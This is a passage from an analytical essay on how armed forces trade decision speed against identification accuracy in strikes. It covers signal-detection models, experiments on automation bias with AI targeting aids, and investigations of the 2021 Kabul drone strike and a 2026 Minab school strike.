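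In another case, the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum, an American ally, said that a Taliban commander was using his former house as a headquarters. A Predator found the house, and an aircraft could have bombed it within minutes. The American intelligence director wanted a second confirmation and sent photographs for Dostum to look at. They took three days to reach him, and by then the Taliban had left. The check made sense because Dostum had several times tried to direct American bombs at his rivals, but delivering the photographs took too long. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* describes what could happen without such a check. American forces hunted a friendly local elder on false information from a personal rival, and the elder responded by starting an insurrection.

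Delay sometimes revealed that a target was not what it had seemed. Franks agreed to an attack on a convoy of about 1,500 enemy fighters if the operations centre could show that it was entirely military. A closer look showed only 500 people, and nobody could establish that all of them were fighters. They dispersed before anyone attacked. The convoy would count as a missed opportunity, but the delay may also have prevented a mistake.

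Much of the evidence about these cases comes from officers who wanted to strike. Lambeth carried out his study for the Air Force command that had run the air war, and relied heavily on interviews with its generals. One of them, David Deptula, has since called it "ridiculous" that no bomb could fall without a four-star commander's approval, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lambeth, by contrast, thinks the strict rules were justified, because heavy civilian casualties might have wrecked the campaign by leading Pakistan to close its airspace, but he objects to how slowly the rules were applied. Headquarters in Florida was eight time zones away, and officers often had to wake someone up to get a decision. Lawyers raised questions about the Hellfire missile while the convoy was in view, although they had had three weeks to settle them before the bombing.

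A well-placed team could be much quicker. *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a strike in Afghanistan that took 19 minutes. The target was in plain view, and an air controller close enough to identify it already had authority to order strikes on certain targets in that area. The force kept its checks but placed the person who could make them close to the target.

### Whether the next place is better or worse

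The formula counts a target as lost once it moves. But the force can often still see it, and the important question is whether it has moved towards civilians or away from them. The Kandahar convoy moved among civilians, while the launcher beside the farmhouse might drive away from them to an empty firing site.

A strike cell should therefore ask where the target is likely to go next. If a convoy is heading into a town, the cell has good reason to speed up its checks while the road is still empty. If a launcher is leaving a village, waiting may make the attack safer for civilians without losing the target, provided a drone can follow the launcher and it isn't about to fire. Waiting is risky in both cases, and the risk depends on roads, sensor coverage and the target's habits, which staff can study beforehand.

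Extra time also helps only if people use it to question what they believe. In August 2021 an American strike cell spent eight hours making a series of assumptions without correcting its mistaken belief, before an attack in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan strike* report gives the later finding as "confirmation bias", the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief.

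### The doctrine of faster decisions

The American preference for fast decisions owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means using experience and expectations to make sense of what one has observed. A side that gets through the loop faster can change the situation before its opponent has reacted to the previous change, so the opponent keeps making decisions that no longer fit the situation.

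The Scud hunt supports this argument better than most air battles do. The coalition had far better aircraft and sensors, but Iraqi crews could set up, fire and leave before the bombs arrived. An opponent who knows that a force takes 50 minutes to respond can plan to leave within 40, and will then escape every time instead of occasionally. A slow force may therefore lose a whole class of targets, and users of the formula would miss this loss if they assumed that m stayed the same. Each launcher that escapes can also fire again, and the people it fires at had no say in how long the checks took.

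But faster decisions help only when decision-making is causing the delay. Instant approval would not have helped a pilot in 1991 who couldn't find the launcher, though it might have helped several times in 2001. If a force misunderstands what it is looking at, getting through the loop quickly will also bring it to the wrong target sooner. Boyd's scheme allows for this by putting orientation before decision.

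The Pentagon has taken up the idea of decision speed in its AI policy. In its 2023 strategy, as summarised by the Department of the Air Force, it promised "rapid, well-informed decisions" and a lasting "decision advantage". In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, said more bluntly that "speed wins" and ordered officials to measure "operational cycle time" in seven leading AI projects. One of these will develop AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain.

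The speed that the memorandum calls for is mostly speed of adoption. For example, it calls for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and it sets up a board to remove bureaucratic barriers. Its best argument is that rivals are also adopting AI, so a force that takes years to field software will fight with tools that its enemy has learned to beat. This is a reason to test and buy software faster, but it doesn't show that an officer should approve a strike in ten seconds instead of sixty.

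The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whatever its merits for buying software, that rule is too general for a single strike, where whether to wait depends on how long the target will stay and what the check might find. Measuring only total cycle time could hide this difference, because a project would get the same credit for dropping a search for civilians as for repairing a radio link. Recording the time spent on approval, checking, communication and flight separately would show which of them is worth shortening.

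Some checks can be built into the targeting process instead of added as extra reviews at the end. An essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that legal and ethical limits work better when designers build them into models, interfaces and command procedures than when outside reviewers add them periodically. For instance, if software shows the no-strike list beside each recommended target, the analyst can check it without making another call. The essay also calls for the military to treat "decision-space" as a domain of warfare, so it isn't arguing against speed.

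### Restraint in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told his troops to limit air strikes and other heavy fire where civilians might be present. He accepted that this would sometimes put soldiers at greater risk. The policy became known as "courageous restraint". Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, review the evidence for the policy, including their own earlier research. Felter, a retired US Army colonel, had led an advisory team in McChrystal's command, and members of that team carried out one of the studies.

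The researchers used military records of attacks and civilian casualties to see what happened in an area after troops harmed civilians. In Iraq, a typical incident caused by the American-led coalition led to about two more insurgent attacks in an average district over the next two weeks. The province's tip lines received about 1.6 fewer calls over the following week. In Afghanistan, civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force led to more attacks on it for 14 weeks. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro told a Washington audience that avoiding ten average incidents in Helmand Province would mean six fewer attacks on American personnel and one fewer American casualty.

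This evidence is observational, so fighting that was already getting worse could have produced both more civilian casualties and more attacks. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because attacks increased much more after the NATO-led force harmed civilians than after the Taliban did. Worsening violence alone would not easily explain that difference.

The policy seems to have changed how troops fought. In the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell from about 0.04 per combat incident to 0.02. The fall began in late May, when commanders started to stress the issue but before the written directive. There was no comparison group, so other changes in the war may account for some of the fall.

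Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, who caused most civilian deaths, and that this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year. An Army Ranger officer described a platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled building and had a man seriously wounded. Its superiors refused its request for a Hellfire strike and told it to withdraw. Any benefit from that decision would have gone to villagers and soldiers whom the platoon would never meet.

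These studies measured the effects of harming civilians but didn't time any decisions, and troops often showed restraint by choosing a smaller weapon or leaving rather than by waiting and then firing. The results still bear on delay, because a check that prevents a civilian death may also prevent later attacks and preserve the tips that help a force find its next target. In January 2010, a US Marine battalion in Helmand held its fire while an angry crowd threw bricks at it. Over the following months it was among the most successful units in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told it where the bombs were.

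The military benefit of restraint depends on the kind of war. Felter and Shapiro argue that information from civilians can decide a counterinsurgency, but that civilian deaths do much less to weaken an army in a conventional war between states. A force hunting missile launchers deep inside another country, with few local informants, still has moral and legal reasons for restraint but can't count on the same military benefit. Its targets may also be about to fire, while a few gunmen in a village may still be findable next week.

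General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, kept the emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths but gave equal moral weight to protecting troops. He also barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions. Lambeth had found the same problem in 2001, when each level of command interpreted its guidance cautiously and sometimes added another safeguard. A commander who has accepted one five-minute check may in practice get three. If targets stay in place for ten minutes on average, that raises the share lost from 39% to 78%.

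## What haste costs in mistaken identification

A check that lets some launchers escape may still be worthwhile if it stops the strike cell from bombing the wrong vehicle. Its value depends on how much more accurately people tell launchers from lorries when they have longer to look.

People make more errors when they must answer faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) describes the usual explanation. An observer collects evidence bit by bit and, because each bit is unreliable, keeps a running total for each possible answer, deciding when one total reaches a set bound. Lowering the bound speeds up decisions, but a few misleading glimpses can then be enough to reach it, because misleading evidence has less time to cancel out.

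### Misses, false alarms and viewing time

An analyst who takes a launcher for a lorry has made a miss. One who takes a lorry for a launcher has made a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, explains how often these mistakes happen using two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the analyst can tell launchers from lorries. The threshold, c, reflects how much evidence the analyst wants before calling something a launcher. If H is the share of launchers that the analyst correctly calls launchers, and F is the share of lorries that the analyst wrongly calls launchers, then

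d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. When c is zero, the analyst is as likely to misjudge a launcher as a lorry.

A commander who tells analysts to be more careful about civilians raises their threshold for identifying a target, so they make fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Only higher sensitivity can reduce both errors. Setting the threshold in advance, as Santoro proposes in his Modern War Institute essay, can't make up for a poor view of the target. Overall accuracy can hide a change in threshold, so experimenters do better to measure sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) separately, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) does in an experiment on 290 people in Britain who worked with different kinds of AI help.

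If every second of viewing adds the same amount of new evidence, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of viewing time, because the evidence builds up in proportion to time while random errors partly cancel and build up more slowly. The table below assumes that d′ is 1 after five seconds. The last column shows what happens if the analyst sets the threshold high enough to keep false alarms to 5%.

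| Viewing time | d′ | Error rate with c at zero | Launchers missed if false alarms are 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 | 31% | 74% |
| 20 s | 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 45 s | 3 | 7% | 9% |

The first 15 extra seconds cut the error rate by 15 percentage points, while the next 25 cut it by only 9. A hurried analyst can still protect civilians by demanding strong evidence, but will then miss about three-quarters of the launchers. These numbers will be different for real sensors and targets, so a force has to measure them.

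In this example, an analyst who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough would reach the same 7% error rate in about 23 seconds per vehicle on average, instead of spending 45 seconds on every one. This stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test, a statistically optimal procedure that *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* links to the standard model of accumulating evidence. Obvious cases end early, which leaves more time for doubtful ones.

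### When few tracks are hostile

Most aircraft that radar detects are harmless, which makes alarms much less reliable than they seem. Suppose that 1% of tracks are hostile and that an identification system correctly identifies 95% of both hostile and harmless tracks. Out of 10,000 tracks, it will raise the alarm for 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, will be correct.

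In a heavy raid where half the tracks are hostile, the same system's alarms would be true 95% of the time. An officer therefore has more reason to check an alarm on a quiet day than during an attack. A second check of equal accuracy would raise the share of true alarms on the quiet day from 16% to about 78%, but it would also mean missing about five more of the 100 hostile tracks. The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, and it adds nothing if both rely on the same faulty transponder reading.

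### Experiments with trained and untrained people

In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short films of a person approaching soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some of the films had labels added to imitate object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the labels had no significant effect, whether right or wrong. Trainees who saw clear films decided correctly 78% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw dark, blurred ones.

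The trainees had most trouble with an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimate that, with clear films, trainees made the correct decision about 94% of the time when a person in uniform held a rifle but only 32% when the person held the camera. Blurring the film reduced the camera figure to 20%. A correct label did little to stop trainees from shooting. However, only 27 trainees saw the blurred films, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the labels.

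Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people relied heavily on a machine's advice. They tested 135 people, whom they do not describe as military. Each person saw eight images, marked as enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each, and then had to recall how one had been marked. Participants were right 72% of the time. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%, although the robot had told them it could be wrong.

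The participants in these two experiments had very different amounts of evidence of their own. The Australian trainees could watch the person for themselves and mostly ignored the labels, even when the labels would have helped. Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Those who deferred to the robot had started out less confident (49 on a scale of 100) than those who did not (66).

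Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers estimate that when AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the public had scored only 52% in practice, about what guessing would give, against the cadets' 77%, so they had little reason to stick to their own answers.

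Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials. They treat this as algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of machines, which they also see in the USS Vincennes crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The 44% probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. It covers 516 trials, roughly the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice.

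The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, ran two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Showing them more of the underlying information removed the gap. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it also led them to consider the software's advice more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias but urges caution about a single study. Willingness to approve a strike also isn't a measure of accuracy, so the result doesn't show that these people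 would catch the software's mistakes.

Advice from another person can be as influential as advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months and then decide how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. Nearly all of them changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. There was no correct answer, so these changes were not necessarily errors. But a force that adds a second human opinion as a safeguard should have the second person judge the evidence before hearing the first person's opinion.

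Tiredness can make the problem worse. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, automatic cues didn't improve performance at times of day when participants were alert. Participants became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. A tired operator may therefore be less likely to ask for a second look when one is needed.

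### Automation bias when time is short

These results don't directly show how people's reliance on AI changes when they have less time for the same decision. Holbrook's findings suggest that it grows, because people deferred to the AI more often when they were unsure, and having less time to look usually leaves people less sure.

Some of that extra reliance is reasonable. In the table above, an observer is right 69% of the time after five seconds. If an independent aid is right 84% of the time, the observer should follow it whenever they disagree. After 45 seconds, the observer is right 93% of the time and should overrule the aid. Following the aid becomes automation bias when the observer trusts it more than its accuracy justifies. But an officer who always follows the aid will make the same mistakes as the aid, so requiring that officer's approval adds delay without improving identification.

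An inaccurate aid can also do more harm than good. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews found this happens below about 70% reliability. He warns that this average comes from very different studies and may not apply to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that the American targeting system Maven was about 60% accurate in identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers are too old to describe current software, but they illustrate a continuing risk that an aid may be least accurate when operators can't see well and most want to rely on it.

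Software that finds more targets can also leave people less time for each decision. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with a system that could generate 50 a day. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each of those 50. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected fighters in Gaza, said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving operators more time to review each target would not have removed the main source of risk.

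### When more time does not help

The square-root rule assumes that each look provides independent evidence. In practice, looks often share an error, for instance because a tree hides the same part of a vehicle throughout the video. Suppose the errors in any two five-second looks have a correlation of 0.25. Sensitivity after n looks is then

d′ = 1/√(0.25 + 0.75/n)

which can never exceed 2. After nine looks, or 45 seconds, the error rate is 19% instead of 7%, and however long the analyst watches, it won't fall below 16%. A view from another angle could help more than an hour of the same video.

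Old records can cause the same difficulty. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. The school stood beside a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports, citing people briefed on preliminary findings, that the American command based the coordinates on outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If the preliminary findings are right, another hour spent on the same file would not have helped. Staff needed recent information, which they could have found on the school's own website and in satellite images that showed a wall between the school and the base. Because the building couldn't move, they could have looked for this information without losing the target.

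Several sources can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. The snipers and machine-gunners may well have seen movement, but that didn't establish who was moving. A third report of movement would have made Ramos more confident without identifying the people his teams had seen.

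AI can also filter out relevant alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander doesn't know there was a choice to make. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but discounts them. Extra time for review will help only if the commander can see what the software left out.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell in Qatar mistook Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed his car around the city. Officials said he had visited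 an Islamic State safe house. The New York Times later found that the building was his boss's home, where he was picking up a laptop. He had also loaded containers of water into the car to take home to his family.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings, which rest partly on interviews with 22 people directly involved. They had sincerely believed that the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted intelligence and the car's movements over eight hours. Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an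 aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

Confirmation bias makes accumulated evidence less reliable. Once the cell believed that Ahmadi was an attacker, it could count an ordinary errand as further evidence against him, so it became more certain without becoming more accurate. A ninth hour of watching in the same way would probably have made its members even more certain.

Time did matter in other ways. Said told reporters that he had weeks to study the data while the cell had only hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, CBS News reports. A short delay then might have saved lives if someone had used it only to look for civilians. Said recommended reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike, adding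 procedures to reduce confirmation bias, and sharing information better. He thought better communication might have raised more doubts about the strike but might not have prevented it.

Said also warned against drawing wider conclusions from a strike carried out under such unusual pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that the case raises basic questions about the methods behind American drone strikes. Analysts often have to infer a stranger's intentions from his movements, and they can misread ordinary behaviour even without the exceptional threat that existed at the airport.

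### When to stop waiting

A strike cell should keep waiting as long as it expects better identification to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a civilian lorry. Bombing a lorry would kill four people, and so would leaving a launcher free to fire. Both kinds of vehicle stay for ten minutes on average, as in the earlier model of target loss. If the cell's error rate falls according to the square-root rule, the expected deaths are roughly as follows.

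| Extra waiting | Deaths avoided by better identification | Deaths added by escapes |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 20 s | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| From 20 to 45 s | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| From 45 to 80 s | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| From 80 to 125 s | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The best time to decide is after about 75 seconds. If vehicles stay for only a minute on average, it is after about 21 seconds, when the cell would still be wrong about 15% of the time. If they stay for an hour on average, it is after a little over two minutes. Staying sixty times as long justifies only about six times as much watching, because by then the same view adds little new information. With an hour available, the cell should seek evidence from a different kind of source, such as a second sensor or someone who knows the farm.

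Deciding doesn't have to mean firing. The cell should fire only if the evidence favours "launcher" over "lorry" by more than this ratio:

(chance of a lorry ÷ chance of a launcher) × (harm from bombing a lorry ÷ harm from sparing a launcher)

In the example, the ratio is 1. If only 1% of such vehicles were launchers, the ratio would be 99, and the cell would need far stronger evidence. If more watching is unlikely to provide that evidence, the cell should let the vehicle go.

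For a ship under attack, waiting does little harm until the decision window closes. Suppose the crew's accuracy improves with time at the same rate as the analyst's. Against the subsonic missile in the earlier example, the crew could take 51 seconds and be wrong about 5% of the time, or decide within 37 seconds to leave time for a second shot and be wrong about 9% of the time. Against the supersonic missile, they would have only seven seconds and would be wrong about 28% of the time.

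All these calculations depend on knowing the real error rate, and confidence is a poor guide to it. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The people who followed Ahmadi's car were also confident. A force should therefore estimate error rates from tests and from investigations of past strikes, including strikes that nobody doubted at the time.

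## Deciding in advance: rules of engagement, target lists and kill boxes

A ship's crew facing a supersonic missile may have seven seconds to think, and a strike cell watching a launcher may have a minute or two before further watching does more harm than good. Armed forces therefore do much of their thinking beforehand. In this front-loaded deliberation, people make judgements and store them in rules, lists and zones so that others can apply them quickly during an encounter.

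### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Rules of engagement for self-defence usually allow force in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own side. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force, which a crew has to infer from behaviour, for example when an aircraft locks a fire-control radar on to their ship. In the United States, the defense secretary approves standing rules that let a unit defend itself in either case, and commanders in each region can add to them. The captain still has to judge whether an aircraft has shown hostile intent, but doesn't first have to call headquarters for permission, which could take five minutes when only 51 seconds are available.

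Governments can settle more in advance by declaring an enemy force hostile. Crews may then attack its aircraft as soon as they identify them. Suppose a crew detects an aircraft 150 km away, flying towards them at 250 metres per second, and the aircraft does nothing threatening until it is 50 km away. If the crew has to wait for a threatening act, they lose 400 seconds. A declaration removes that wait, but the crew then depends entirely on having identified the aircraft correctly, because they no longer wait for its behaviour to confirm what it is.

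### Weapon control status

Air-defence units also work under a weapon control status, a one-word order from the area's air-defence commander, who can change it by radio.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Targets attacking them, or targets that a superior orders them to engage | Passes unless it attacks |
| Tight | Targets they have positively identified as hostile | Passes unless it attacks |
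| Free | Anything they have not positively identified as friendly | May be shot down |

Suppose 20 hostile and 200 harmless aircraft cross the area in a day. The crew correctly identify 14 of the hostile ones and 190 of the harmless ones, but can't identify the other 16 (six hostile and ten harmless). Under "tight", the six hostile aircraft get through unless they attack the crew, while under "free" the crew may shoot down the ten harmless ones. By setting the status, the commander has in effect decided how the crew will treat all 16 before any of them takes off. In signal detection terms, changing the status moves the crew's threshold for firing but doesn't change their sensitivity.

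A status of "free" saves the time a crew would otherwise spend looking for positive evidence that a target is hostile, which can be most of the decision window. Commanders can limit the danger by setting the status separately for each type of target, for example "free" for ballistic missiles, which are never civilian, and "tight" for aircraft.

### Target lists and no-strike lists

For planned strikes, staff record their judgements in advance on lists. Analysts propose a building, collect pictures and coordinates, and describe what the enemy uses it for. Staff then vet the target by checking whether that intelligence is accurate, and validate it by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on the headquarters' target list. Some of these go on a restricted list because they may be attacked only under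 certain conditions, such as at night or, for a radio mast, after consulting the intelligence staff who are listening to it. Hospitals, schools and places of worship go on the no-strike list.

This work can take weeks or months, but once it is complete a commander can order the strike in minutes. The staff then have to choose a weapon and a time, and confirm that nothing has changed. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defense official says that specialists designate targets years in advance with layers of oversight, but that nobody might review an entry again until someone considers a strike.

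A mistake on one list also tends to produce a mistake on the other. If analysts have recorded a school as a barracks, it goes on the target list and stays off the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists reveals no conflict. Staff who forecast civilian harm will count the people inside as soldiers.

### Kill boxes

A kill box is an area where the coordination needed for an attack is done in advance. A senior commander marks out the area on a shared grid and opens it for a set period, after staff have cleared the airspace and made sure that no friendly troops are inside. In 1991 the coalition used boxes about 30 miles on a side over Iraq and Kuwait. If another round of coordination would take five minutes and targets stay for ten minutes on average, an open box prevents the loss of the four in ten targets that would leave during the wait.

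Aircrew operating in a kill box still have to identify the target, obey the rules of engagement and consider nearby civilians. A kill box can also go out of date much faster than a target list, because friendly troops may advance and families may flee along roads that were empty when the planners drew the box. Commanders therefore have good reason to open boxes for only hours at a time and to close them quickly.

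### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise a weapon's future actions in an explicit contract, without time pressure and with expert advice. The commander would then be responsible for what the weapon did later, even if it acted too fast for anyone to follow.

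Commanders would do most of their deliberating in advance, while working with the system in trials and exercises. Simulations would slow down a fast system so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance craft, to keep their attention. Commanders would also have to decide when doing nothing is wrong, for instance whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. Devitt argues that a commander who has seen only part of the evidence can't take full responsibility for the directive, much as a misled patient hasn't validly consented to treatment.

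The main objection is that nobody can write a rule for a case they haven't imagined. Devitt herself cites some evidence for this, a medical review reporting that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations didn't cover. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they have planned in detail, and that the machine won't depart from the agreement.

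That is a good answer for a narrow task, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. In a town, it's a drawback that the machine will carry out the directive even after the facts behind it have changed. A relative or doctor at the bedside can interpret a patient's wishes in light of what has happened since, but nobody can do this for a weapon that acts in seconds. The simplest substitute would be to make the weapon hold fire whenever conditions fall outside those its commander tested. A strike cell could accept this, but holding fire may be fatal for a ship under attack.

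Patients also accept risks for themselves, while commanders accept them mostly on behalf of other people. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal blame and moral injury (lasting distress at having done wrong). That gives them a reason to take care, but they have much less at stake than the people the weapon might hit.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on the primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, resulted from a once-correct judgement that nobody withdrew when the building changed, not from a failure to foresee something unusual.

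Satellite images from 2013 showed the Minab school building inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence separated the building from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). But the American target database still listed the building as part of the base.

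An analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, nobody acted on the finding because the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

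The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy hadn't been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, but that President Trump made it a priority of the war. Entries that analysts had had little reason to update may therefore have suddenly become urgent. CNN's sources, quoted in Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), said senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, cites two sources who said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The Decoder reports that vetting is optional and that it was unclear whether Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had asked for it.

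Few specialists in civilian harm remained to object. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for this work under the previous administration. Under Hegseth it cut their number by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even ten people couldn't have examined every target in the last few days, at about a hundred each, but they might have caught the error by working through the list over the preceding months.

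Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an Iranian figure of at least 175, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children.

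Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary American inquiry soon pointed to American forces. The officer leading the Pentagon's formal investigation submitted findings to Central Command in April. In September, officials told Bloomberg that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports that by mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections. These accounts come mainly from unnamed officials.

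A United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission concluded that failing to update the database and to confirm that the building was a military objective amounted to recklessness, which is worse than negligence. The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. If the mission is right, commanders can't meet the duty to verify a target just by pointing to an old entry on a validated list.

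### Whether to blame the software or the people

Those who blame AI point to Maven, the targeting software made by the American company Palantir. Central Command's staff used it to build and vet proposed target lists, among other tasks, in minutes rather than hours. Bloomberg reported that some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Erfan takes this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike, but the addition doesn't show that Palantir had previously promised such a function.

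Others blame people. Semafor ran the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. People had classified the building as military long before this war and failed to correct the entry. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon's target selection process. Writing before Bloomberg's September report, she also warned that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further.

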